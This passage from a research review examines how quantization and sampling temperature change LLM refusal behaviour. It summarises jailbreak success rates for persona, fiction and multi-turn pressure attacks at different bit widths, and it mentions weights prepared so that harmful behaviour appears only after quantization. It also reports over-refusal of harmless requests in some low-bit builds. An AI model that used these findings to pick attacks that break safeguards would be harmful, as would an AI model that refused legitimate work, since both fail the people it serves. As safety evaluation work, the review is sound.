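Researchers also often test models at temperature 0, while chat programs usually add some randomness. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested whether this randomness and quantization worsen each other's effects on safety. They ran nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

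At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety, and that 4-bit or 8-bit builds can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

The tests showed no sign that quantization and high temperature systematically compound. If quantization alone raised the jailbreak success rate by 4 points and high temperature alone raised it by 6, compounding would mean that the two together raised it by more than 10. In most tests, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

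Higher temperature made individual decisions much less stable. For vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of how often decisions changed reached 53% at temperature 1, even where the average success rate hardly changed. In Larsen's study, the share of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with changing labels rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Across the four models in that study, compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the replies were less coherent.

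Quantization can also change a model's responses to individual prompts while barely changing its overall compliance rate. Kaya compared three models with their 8-bit builds after forcing the start of each reply. The judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the compliance rates moved by no more than 1.2 points.

A model's decision to refuse can be close or clear-cut. One way to express this is as a margin, *m*, the amount by which the model favours refusing over complying. A large positive margin means a firm refusal, one just above zero a borderline refusal, and a negative margin means that the model complies. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied how low-bit rounding changes such margins in 16 language models. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises their proposal, the new margin is roughly

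*m*′ ≈ *c* · *m* + *b*

where *c* is usually below 1, so that margins shrink.

Shrinkage alone can't turn a refusal into compliance, because multiplying a positive margin by a positive *c* leaves it positive, but adding a negative offset *b* can. With *c* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.5, a margin of 3 falls to 1.9 and the build still refuses, while a margin of 0.5 falls to −0.1 and the build complies. If *b* were +0.5 instead, a request that the original accepted with a margin of −0.5 would move to 0.1, and the build would refuse it. A rule describing how all builds weaken close decisions can therefore fit both builds that refuse more than the original and builds that refuse less.

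*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the rule on a small model that classifies inputs instead of writing text. Rounding to 4 bits hardly shrank the model's margins, but it shifted them downwards and added noise. Decisions with small margins were still the most likely to change.

*QuantiBias* (2026) treats the rounding error as random noise, which gives a rough idea of how much each bit matters. If a refusal's margin is twice the typical error, the refusal flips about 2% of the time. Removing one bit doubles the typical error and raises the chance of a flip to about 16%. Halving the margin has the same effect, so such a request needs one more bit for the same reliability. On this account, refusals of openly harmful requests, which tend to have wide margins, should survive at lower precision than closer judgements do, such as how to answer a question that invites bias. Agnihotri and colleagues' results for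 requests to deceive fit this pattern.

### Why the audits disagree

Quantization seems to weaken safety in very small models and in builds with fewer than 4 bits. In 4-bit builds of models with 3 billion weights or more, it does not seem to consistently weaken or strengthen safety. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds are the main exception.

Bit width accounts for part of the disagreement. At 8 bits, the reported changes are small. Kadadekar's Q8_0 builds changed judged refusal by at most 2.6 points, and Agnihotri and colleagues' 8-bit builds changed compliance with unsafe requests by at most 3.1. But fewer bits do not always mean fewer refusals. In Kadadekar's audit, Q2_K builds, at about 3 bits per weight, lost far fewer refusals than the worst AWQ and GPTQ builds, which nominally use 4.

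The quantization method also matters, but its effect depends on the model. Kharinaev and colleagues applied four methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and used Gemma 2 27B to judge replies to 1,067 questions chosen because a model was likely to refuse them. QUIK keeps the most important parts of the model at higher precision, while QuIP# and AQLM round weights in groups instead of one at a time. The table gives the share of safe replies:

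| Method | Bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |

Among the 4-bit methods, QUIK was the safest for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Testing only QUIK on Llama would have suggested that quantization is harmless, while testing it only on Mistral would have shown a loss of 8 points. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4. Kharinaev and colleagues later extended the audit to 66 quantized variants and, by Kaya's summary, no method was consistently the safest.

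Nine of the ten quantized builds in the table gave fewer safe replies than their originals. This suggests that quantization weakens safety, although a reply that is no longer safe is not necessarily harmful. The language experts also labelled the replies of Llama at 2 bits with QuIP#. Safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%, while unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, which accounts for most of the remaining drop in safe replies.

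Smaller models generally lost more refusals. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 lost 62 to 68 points at 1 billion weights and 21 to 23 points at 3 billion. Both Qwen2.5 1.5B builds in these formats failed, while the 7B builds apparently passed. Small models often have weaker safety training too, so either that or their size could explain the losses. SmolLM3-3B had the weakest safety of Prasad and Pal's nine models and was the only one with a clear decline, which suggests that the strength of the original model's refusals matters.

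The choice of judge can determine whether a study finds an effect at all, especially if the judge counts incoherent replies as compliance. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137* found that automated safety classifiers and language-model judges hardly agreed on replies from compressed models and other efficiency tests. Their agreement was 0.147 overall and 0.013 on plain harmful requests, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences between judges are a less convincing explanation for the conflicting AWQ results. Kadadekar used a language-model judge and Prasad and Pal used a panel of them, and a difference in strictness would have to be enormous to turn a neutral result into a loss of more than 50 points.

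The choice of requests also biases the results. If the original model refuses 98 of 100 plain harmful requests, a quantized build can refuse at most two more but up to 98 fewer. Rounding errors would then tend to lower the refusal rate even if they were equally likely to push any decision toward refusal or compliance. Audits that test well-trained models with plain requests are therefore more likely to find that refusals fell than that they rose. On jailbreak prompts, the original may refuse only about half the time, which leaves a build about as much room to refuse more as to refuse less.

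## Attack types tested at several levels of precision

Li and colleagues argue that when a quantized build is easier to jailbreak, the reason is that it has become worse at recognising disguised requests, rather than that it refuses less of everything. In their account, compression makes a model less robust to variations in wording, so it mistakes harmful requests for harmless ones. If they are right, lower precision should help persona attacks, virtualisation and split requests more than it helps plain requests.

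To test whether quantization helps some attacks more than others, researchers have to separate an attack's success rate from how much quantization raises it. Suppose plain requests succeed 5% of the time on the original model and 25% on a quantized build, while a persona attack goes from 30% to 50%. The persona attack is stronger on both versions, but quantization raised both success rates by 20 percentage points, so it didn't help the persona attack more than the plain requests. Few studies have run both kinds of request at several bit widths.

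### Eight strategies at six levels

The largest such study, *Technical Report 139* (March 2026), covers Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B at six GGUF levels from Q8_0 to Q2_K. The researchers sent each build 50 harmful requests under each of eight strategies, 9,600 conversations in all. They did not test the 16-bit originals, so Q8_0 is the baseline.

One strategy was the plain request alone, and another placed it after several harmless messages. The other six used scripted conversations of four or five messages, and three of these are relevant here. Role_play is a persona attack. Attention_shift includes some virtualisation, because the user distracts the model partly by reframing the conversation as fiction. In context_fusion, the user spreads the harmful intent over several messages. This is payload splitting only in the broad sense, because no single prompt contains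 all the pieces and an instruction to join them.

Averaged over all the builds, the persona attack was barely more successful than the plain request. The average hides a large difference between Qwen and the Llama models. In the table, the last column and Qwen's figure for plain requests follow from the published averages and slopes:

| Strategy | All four models | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The three Llama models |
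|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23.50% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| role_play | 25.67% | 67.3% | 11.8% |
| attention_shift | 32.33% | 93.3% | 12.0% |
| context_fusion | 24.08% | 67.3% | 9.7% |

On Qwen, each of these disguises worked far better than asking plainly, as mismatched generalisation would predict if the model's safety training covered mostly plain requests. On the Llama models, they worked worse. Meta may have trained against similar scripts, since all of these follow published attacks, or an elaborate setup may itself make the Llama models more likely to refuse.

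Precision also affected the four models differently. These are the success rates averaged over all eight strategies, with 400 conversations behind each figure:

| Model | Q8_0 | Q6_K | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.75% | 1.75% | 3.75% | 5.75% | 9.75% | 61.50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.75% | 6.75% | 2.75% | 3.25% | 0.50% | 3.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.50% | 23.25% | 14.75% | 26.25% | 56.00% | 44.00% |
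| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.25% | 39.25% | 42.75% | 55.50% | 53.75% | 83.75% |

Llama-3.2-1B resists attacks well until Q2_K, where its resistance collapses. Qwen2.5-1.5B is weak at every level and weakest at Q2_K. Llama-3.1-8B is weakest at Q3_K_M rather than at the lowest precision.

Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 7% throughout, and role_play and attention_shift never succeeded on it. It also refused more plain requests at Q3_K_M (96%) than at Q8_0 (74%). Kaya likewise found a 4-bit build of this model harder to jailbreak than the original. The improvement may be partly over-refusal. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), a synthesis by the same research project, describes over-refusal in low-bit builds of this model. The 9,600 conversations included no harmless requests, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

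### Whether disguised requests gain more

The researchers fitted a straight line to success rate against bits per weight for each combination of model and strategy. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose for each bit removed. A negative number means the attack became less successful as precision fell.

| Model | Plain request | role_play | attention_shift | context_fusion |
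|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.9 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 8.6 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.9 | 14.0 | −2.3 | 8.9 |
| Average | 7.9 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

On average, plain requests gained more from lost precision than any of the three techniques did. They gained 7.9 points per bit lost, compared with an average of 5.4 across all seven multi-turn strategies. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.70), so the study found no sign that quantization helps multi-turn attacks more than plain requests.

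This null result is weaker than the number of conversations suggests. The test compared 28 slopes for multi-message strategies with only four for plain requests, one per model. Those four range from −4.0 to 17.0, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. The evidence doesn't support extra sensitivity, but it can't rule out a moderate amount.

The slopes are also uninformative for attacks that already succeed almost every time, because those attacks have no room to improve. On Qwen, for example, attention_shift succeeded 98% of the time at Q8_0. A straight line also describes a sudden collapse poorly. For role_play on Llama-3.2-1B, the published slope and quality of fit imply that the attack never succeeded above Q2_K but succeeded on about 34% of requests at Q2_K.

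Llama-3.2-1B gives the fairest comparison because plain and role_play requests both started near zero. Between Q8_0 and Q2_K, plain requests rose from 6% to 68%, while role_play rose from zero to about 34%. Qwen is the only model on which the persona may have gained more. On that model, role_play rose from 36% to the maximum of 100%, and plain requests rose from 2% to 60%.

The study also reports amplification ratios, which divide an attack's success rate by that of the plain request. The largest ratio is 49, for attention_shift on Qwen at Q8_0 and Q6_K, the two highest levels of precision. It results from Qwen's weakness to that script and its near-perfect refusal of plain requests, not from heavy quantization.

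Average success rates varied more between models than between bit widths or attack strategies. The choice of model accounted for 18.3% of the variation in whether conversations ended in compliance or refusal, compared with 6.7% for bit width and 0.8% for strategy. The interaction between bit width and strategy, which measures whether changing the bit width affects some attacks more than others, accounted for another 1.2%. The remaining 72.9% includes differences between individual requests.

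The figure of 0.8% understates how much an attacker's choice of strategy can matter, because strategies that worked well on Qwen and badly on the Llama models averaged out to similar totals, and the breakdown has no separate term for such differences between models. Within Qwen, strategy accounted for 29.0% of the variation and bit width for 9.0%. Within Llama-3.2-1B, strategy accounted for 1.9% and bit width for 37.9%.

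### Refusals under pressure

In a second experiment, the researchers sent the same 50 requests, in plain form, to each model at five levels of precision. Whenever a model refused, they sent up to eight more messages that appealed to authority or emotion, rephrased the request or otherwise pressed for an answer.

The published slopes for this experiment have the wrong sign. For Llama-3.2-1B, the slope is −0.198 per bit, which would mean that refusals last longer as precision falls. But refusals fell from an average of 92% of replies at Q8_0 to 5% at Q2_K. The table therefore uses the counts for each build. The first figure in the table is the share of requests the model refused initially, and the second is the share it refused throughout.

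| Model | Q8_0 | Q6_K | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94%, 78% | 96%, 88% | 92%, 24% | 82%, 16% | 32%, 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74%, 56% | 76%, 50% | 82%, 56% | 96%, 48% | 88%, 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86%, 0% | 66%, 0% | 64%, 0% | 12%, 2% | 10%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98%, 88% | 98%, 90% | 96%, 24% | 90%, 14% | 40%, 34% |

For the two smallest models, the largest change comes between Q6_K and Q4_K_M. Llama-3.2-1B initially refused almost as many requests at Q4_K_M as at Q6_K, but the share it refused throughout fell from 88% to 24%. Qwen showed nearly the same pattern. A test that used only plain requests would have missed this drop, and Q4_K_M is one of the most popular levels. Even Llama-3.2-3B, which looked safe in the first experiment, later complied with 41 of the 44 requests it initially refused at Q2_K.

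Llama-3.1-8B eventually complied with almost every request it had first refused, even at Q8_0, so quantization can't be the main reason its refusals didn't hold. Qwen at Q2_K eventually complied with only 3 of the 20 requests it still refused, but this result is harder to interpret because only its firmest refusals may have remained at that precision.

These counts may exaggerate how easily refusals collapse, because a single reply scored as compliance counts as the model giving way. If a scorer mislabelled 15% of refusals as compliance, and its errors were independent, eight follow-ups would produce at least one false success 73% of the time. By the researchers' count, Llama-3.2-1B still refused 79% of the follow-up messages at Q4_K_M, while Qwen refused 50%, so occasional scoring errors are less likely to explain all of Qwen's decline.

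### How reliable the scores are

Both experiments used phrase matching to detect refusals, so replies that harmlessly changed the subject or were incoherent could count as compliance. The study has no separate label for incoherent replies.

A second judge, an 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B, also labelled the replies and agreed with phrase matching 65% of the time. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the first experiment, agreement fell from 81.5% at Q8_0 to 54.4% at Q2_K. Scoring errors that grow as precision falls could produce part of the apparent effect of quantization. In the follow-up experiment, the two methods agreed on only 33% of replies at Q4_K_M, so the striking drop at that level is based on some of the least reliable labels.

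No human labelled the replies, so it is impossible to tell which method was more accurate. Banterhearts estimates that the success rates are uncertain by about plus or minus 15 points and considers the rankings more reliable than the rates. That margin may be too narrow at Q2_K, where the two methods disagreed on almost half the replies. The collapse of Llama-3.2-1B is too large for a 15-point error to explain, but such an error could explain many of the differences between neighbouring precision levels.

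The study is also self-published, and nobody else appears to have replicated it. Its scripts were fixed in advance, so they did not adapt to a model's replies as a skilled attacker would. Each combination of model, precision level and strategy had only 50 requests, and the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect was 15 points at the median.

The figures can be erratic. For plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates from Q8_0 down to Q2_K were 14%, 34%, 14%, 36%, 88% and 90%. The rate was 20 points higher at Q6_K than at the less precise Q5_K_M, probably because many of the model's decisions were borderline or the scorer misclassified them.

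*Technical Report 140* gives another reason to doubt those figures. It covers the same four models and six levels, but takes its success rates from the judge model's labels. When the researchers put a single example of compliance before each harmful request, Llama-3.1-8B complied no more than 2% of the time at any level, even Q2_K. It would be strange for a model to comply with 90% of plain requests but refuse nearly all of them after seeing an example of compliance. The extra text may have made the model more cautious, but the different scoring methods are at least as likely an explanation.

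The two studies found the same broad pattern. With up to 128 examples in the prompt, the three Llama models almost never complied at Q4_K_M or above, but all became vulnerable at Q2_K. Qwen was vulnerable at every level, complying up to 40% of the time even at Q8_0. In another part of the study, harmful requests followed long stretches of harmless text, and all four models tended to comply more as precision fell.

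The results at Q4_K_M look worse than those in Kadadekar's 51-combination audit, where judged refusal rates hardly changed at that level. Most of the difference comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which the audit did not include. It refused 86% of plain requests at Q8_0 and 64% at Q4_K_M. For the three models in both studies, refusals of plain requests changed by −2, +8 and −2 percentage points, or at most four requests out of 50.

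The audit also used only single prompts, so it couldn't detect a loss of persistence. Its reassuring result at Q4_K_M may hold for one-off requests but be a poor guide to long conversations. The audit and the multi-turn study agree on plain requests, but they evidently come from the same research programme, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) presents the same 51 combinations and the same second-judge results as Kadadekar.

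### Other tests of persona attacks

An earlier experiment in the same series compared two persona prompts with plain requests on four models. Chimeraforge reports that for each bit of precision removed, compliance rose by 3.0 percentage points for plain requests, 2.4 for a DAN-style persona and 2.1 for a character in a novel. Only prompts that dictated the start of the reply showed a larger rise than plain requests, at 3.6 points, which fits Qi and colleagues' first-token finding.

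The report attributes the character attack's smaller gain to low-bit models losing the coherence they need to stay in role, but the experiment did not test this. A simpler explanation is that Mistral 7B had little room to get worse, because jailbreaks already succeeded against it 87% to 100% of the time at Q8_0. That would reduce the average gain for any attack that was strong from the start.

Heavy quantization can still make a persona jailbreak much more effective. The DAN-style prompt never succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B at 16 bits, Q8_0 or Q4_K_M, but it succeeded 33.3% of the time at Q3_K_S and 70% at Q2_K. Each rate is based on about 30 requests, judged by the same phrase-based scorer as in the multi-turn study.

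The only comparison with human labels comes from Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*. They wrote 56 questions on seven topics, with eight levels of severity for each topic, and tested Vicuna 13B alongside its AWQ and GPTQ builds. For the role-play attack, another model wrote an imaginative context for each question. The human labels gave these success rates:

| Request | Original | AWQ | GPTQ |
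|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.9% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| Role-play | 69.6% | 69.6% | 62.5% |

Plain requests succeeded somewhat more often after quantization, but the role-play attack did not. The largest change was only six questions out of 56, which chance could easily produce, though the direction matches the other two comparisons. Role-play remained the stronger attack on every version, so the fact that quantization didn't make it more successful is not a sign of safety.

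Reusing attacks developed on an original model can make a quantized build look safer than it is. In the same study, PAIR, which uses another model to reword requests, succeeded 94.6% of the time on the original model. When Belkhiter and colleagues sent the resulting prompts to the AWQ build, the rate fell to 66.1%, but when they ran PAIR afresh against that build, it was 85.7%. Much of the drop therefore came from using prompts fitted to a slightly different model. Hand-written personas avoid this problem because nobody has tuned them to one set of weights.

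Together, the three comparisons count against Li and colleagues' explanation, at least for personas. When heavily quantized models fail, they also comply with plainly worded requests, which contain no disguise to misread. The evidence is thin for larger models because none of the models compared had more than 13 billion weights.

### Fiction and split requests

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a fictional setting at different bit widths. The attention_shift script mixes fiction with other distractions, and the novel-character prompt combines it with a persona. Researchers could isolate this effect by using Chowdhury and colleagues' method of adding the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions separately, and repeating it on builds of the same model at different bit widths.

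One result in *Technical Report 139* suggests that the early messages of such a script matter. Qwen at Q3_K_M went along with the setup in 35 of 50 attention_shift conversations, and it complied with the harmful request in 32 of those. It complied in only 4 of the 15 conversations where it had not gone along with the setup. This is consistent with a gradual build-up making compliance more likely, though some requests may be easier at both stages.

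Single-prompt payload splitting remains untested at any bit width. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful indirect evidence in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ builds of three reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion weights against two jailbreaks that target a model's chain of reasoning.

One of these attacks makes the model work through a series of transformations, so it depends on the model's ability much as payload splitting does. GPT-4o rated the harm in each reply on a six-point scale. The average rating fell in four of the six quantized builds. For a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.70 to 0.10 with GPTQ and to 0.20 with AWQ. For QwQ-32B, it rose from 1.24 to 1.72 with GPTQ and slightly with AWQ.

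Yang and colleagues also separated refusals from failed attempts to comply. Compression rarely increased refusals. Where harm ratings fell, the models usually still answered, but the answers didn't work. After quantization, QwQ-32B failed less often and scored higher on one of two mathematics tests, which fits the same explanation.

This supports the earlier prediction that quantization can make a complicated attack less effective, though joining two phrases is much easier for a model than carrying out a chain of transformations.

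## What in the quantized weights changes refusal, and what restores it

When the same program runs a quantized build and the original model, the two differ only in their rounding errors, so any change in refusal must come from those errors. Any errors of that size might shift refusal in a direction that depends on the model, in which case Llama-3.2-3B would refuse more at 4 bits whoever made the build. Alternatively, the direction might depend on the particular errors in each build, in which case two 4-bit copies of the same model could move in opposite directions. Kaya designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

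### Two shifts in opposite directions

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model's main build was a 4-bit copy made by plain rounding, with one scale for every 64 weights. Kaya sent the same prompts to each build and its original at temperature 0. Kaya recorded the main tests before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

There were two settings. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts of mixed kinds and wrote its whole reply. In the forced start, it received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place. The table gives the change in compliance at 4 bits, in percentage points, according to a judge model:

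| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant. Of the jailbreak prompts, 54 worked only on the original Llama and 13 only on the 4-bit build, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With the forced start, 68 requests drew a harmful continuation only from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B and 33 only from its original.

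The Qwen2.5-3B shift was +19.4 points according to human labels, about three times the judge's figure. Most of the disagreement was over replies that reached the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it already contained harmful content, while Kaya, the only human labeller, also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points for the human estimate. Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge considered neither reply harmful, so each labelled pair represents about 16 requests.

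Llama's drop depended on how the reply began. When Kaya made replies to the same jailbreak prompts start with a stock acceptance, the 4-bit build complied about as often as the original (1.3 points less). This fits Qi and colleagues' finding about first tokens.

The 8-bit builds served as a control for changes in wording and labels that don't reflect a real change in compliance. Rerunning an original model reproduced its text exactly, but an 8-bit build matched the original word for word in only 7% to 35% of forced-start replies. Labels changed for up to 10% of prompts, while compliance rates hardly moved. The same thing can happen at 4 bits. In the forced start, the label changed for 104 of Llama's 562 requests, 52 in each direction, so the compliance rate stayed the same.

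The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests when they were written in the style of jailbreaks. On Kaya's set of 210 such requests, refusals rose from 9.5% to 15.2% after quantization, while the rate on plainly worded safe questions stayed at about 17%. The build seems to have become more sensitive to the style of a jailbreak, which blocks some attacks and some legitimate requests. It did not become better at recognising harm. The comparison on the 210 requests was not among the registered tests, and it rests on 17 requests that were newly refused and 5 that were no longer refused.

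The jailbreak prompts mixed many tactics, so they cannot show whether quantization affects personas, fiction and split requests differently. A separate test of 120 harmful questions compared plain wording with various rewordings and found no sign that rewording changed the effect of quantization, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out a difference of several points.

### Errors of the same size in a different pattern

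To find out what caused the two shifts, Kaya made artificial rounding errors. Call the original weights *W* and the real rounding error *E*, so that the 4-bit build is *W* + *E*. The four weights rounded at the start of this subject's introduction to quantization (0.12, −0.40, 0.07 and 0.31) show how the controls work. Each row gives the amounts added to them:

| Version | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
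|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real error, *E* | −0.006 | 0.000 | −0.013 | −0.024 |
| Mirror image, −*E* | +0.006 | 0.000 | +0.013 | +0.024 |
| Shuffled | −0.024 | −0.006 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Random | +0.015 | −0.020 | +0.010 | −0.008 |
| Half size, ½*E* | −0.003 | 0.000 | −0.006 | −0.012 |

The errors in the first four rows have the same overall size, about 0.028, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The mirror image reverses the sign of every error. Shuffling assigns the same errors to different weights, and the random version keeps only the overall size.

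Kaya did this across whole models, for the two cases that had shown a shift. Each case had one mirror image, three shuffled versions and three random ones, all stored at 16 bits. A 16-bit copy of *W* + *E* checked the method. It reproduced both shifts closely, so they come from the values of the weights and not from the software that unpacks a 4-bit file. These are the changes in compliance, in percentage points:

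| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| *W* + *E* at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Average of six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror image, *W* − *E* | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size, *W* + ½*E* | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size, *W* + 2*E* | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the quantization error alone doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant. The real error raised compliance and its mirror image lowered it, while shuffled and random versions of the same size had an average effect close to zero. Llama showed the same pattern with the signs reversed, so the real error lowered compliance and the mirror image raised it.

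The size of a given error still determines how far it moves the model. Each scaled version has weights *W* + *aE*, where *W* is the original weights, *E* is the quantization error, and *a* is −1 for the mirror image, 1 for the real build and 2 for the doubled error. Over that range, compliance changed almost linearly with *a*, rising about 4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B and falling about 7.2 for Llama. If the models had been merely fragile, compliance would have moved in the same direction whether *a* was positive or negative.

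An ordinary quality check can miss a change in refusal behaviour. The half-sized error barely changed the probability that Llama assigned to the original model's harmless replies, but it lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's six shuffled and random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so any one of them would have been a poor control. The three shuffled versions averaged −4.8, almost half the real build's shift of −10.3. Averaging the real build with its mirror image gives (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3, which estimates the part of the shift that does not reverse with the error, so up to a third of Llama's change may be a general response to disturbing the weights. Neither mirror image differed significantly from the original on its own, although both differed clearly from the real build.

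Other quantization methods provide a further test, because they produce different errors at similar sizes:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged the models' general predictions more than the plain build did, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance almost unchanged. Q4_K_M did not shift either model's compliance. Its larger size does not explain this for Qwen2.5-3B, because a plain build with the same 5.00 bits per weight raised that model's compliance by 4.1 points. Builds of one model can therefore behave differently at the same size, so audits of different builds may legitimately disagree.

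The table also shows that, although the particular error matters, Llama's drop can't depend on one exact error pattern. MXFP4's errors on Llama were nearly perpendicular to the plain build's, with a median cosine similarity of 0.07, but they pushed compliance further in the same direction. Different errors evidently share some property that affects refusal, and the controls do not identify it.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and compliance with harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%. Random noise raised perplexity much further, to 13.9, but raised compliance only to 15.7%. The noisy model was also less compliant than the 4-bit one under two other scoring methods. The researchers did not match the noise to the rounding error, so this is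 weaker evidence than Kaya's controls, but it comes from a different model and software.

An attacker can also exploit the dependence on particular errors by preparing weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, as research cited by Kaya shows.

### What changes inside the model

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that quantization barely rotated the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger rotation might have stopped the models from refusing in the usual way. The directions extracted from each model's 8-bit and AWQ builds had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original's, and they appeared in the same layer and at the same token position. Pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, changed the direction much more, with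 similarities from 0.34 to 0.90.

Their conclusion that quantized models stay safe because they keep the original refusal mechanism does not follow. Kadadekar made the same measurement on AWQ and GPTQ builds and found a similarity above 0.97 in all of them, including those that had lost more than 50 points of refusal. Even among pruned models, a larger rotation did not always mean less safety. One pruned Llama-3 with a similarity of 0.73 complied with 1% of plain harmful requests, while another with a similarity of 0.90 complied with 4%.

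The refusal direction can stay intact while the strength with which a prompt activates it changes. For example, if the refusal direction is the horizontal axis, an activation can move from (3, 4) to (1, 4) without the axis turning. Kaya therefore measured each activation's position along the original model's refusal direction, just before the reply continued.

The shifts in activations partly matched the changes in behaviour. The activations of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B lay 0.80 units further towards compliance than the original's, and those of the mirror-image version lay 0.13 units the other way. But MXFP4 moved the activations by 0.61 units and one random version moved them by 0.66, and neither made the model more compliant. On the free-start jailbreaks, the 4-bit build's activations moved 1.42 units with no significant change in compliance. Across 15 versions of the model, activation position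 and compliance were not significantly correlated. For Llama the correlation was significant but moderate, and doubling the error, which made the model refuse most, moved its activations towards compliance.

Another explanation is that rounding error is largest in the parts of a model that handle safety. To test this, Kadadekar compared the original model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts and picked out the 5% of neurons in each layer that differed most. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference far too large to be chance. This could help explain why quantization sometimes weakens refusal without reducing quality. However, the excess appeared across the AWQ and GPTQ builds generally and did not identify which ones failed. Neither did changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token.

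None of these measurements can replace testing a build's replies, but they are relevant to choosing a repair. Chhabra and Khalili's method strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer of a compressed model, and it lowered some attack success rates by up to 41% in relative terms. They tested it only on pruned models. There is less reason to expect it to help a quantized build, because the direction is usually still there.

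### Patching a build after quantization

Retraining the quantized weights is a more direct approach. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) send the same prompts to the original and quantized models and treat the original's reply as the better of each pair. They then train the quantized model on these pairs with DPO so that it answers more like the original. They choose which weights to update using a score based on how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions, then round the result back to low precision.

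In a test on 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, patching 60% of the weights reduced compliance with harmful instructions from 42.2% to 1.8%, close to the original model's 0.3%. The patch took 1.2 hours of GPU time. Updating only 20% of the weights left compliance at 13.9%, so the results do not support the idea that the model's safety depends on a small set of critical weights. In a related test, ordinary DPO restored refusals just as well. The main advantage of selecting weights was speed, with one kind of build taking 1.2 hours instead of 3.8.

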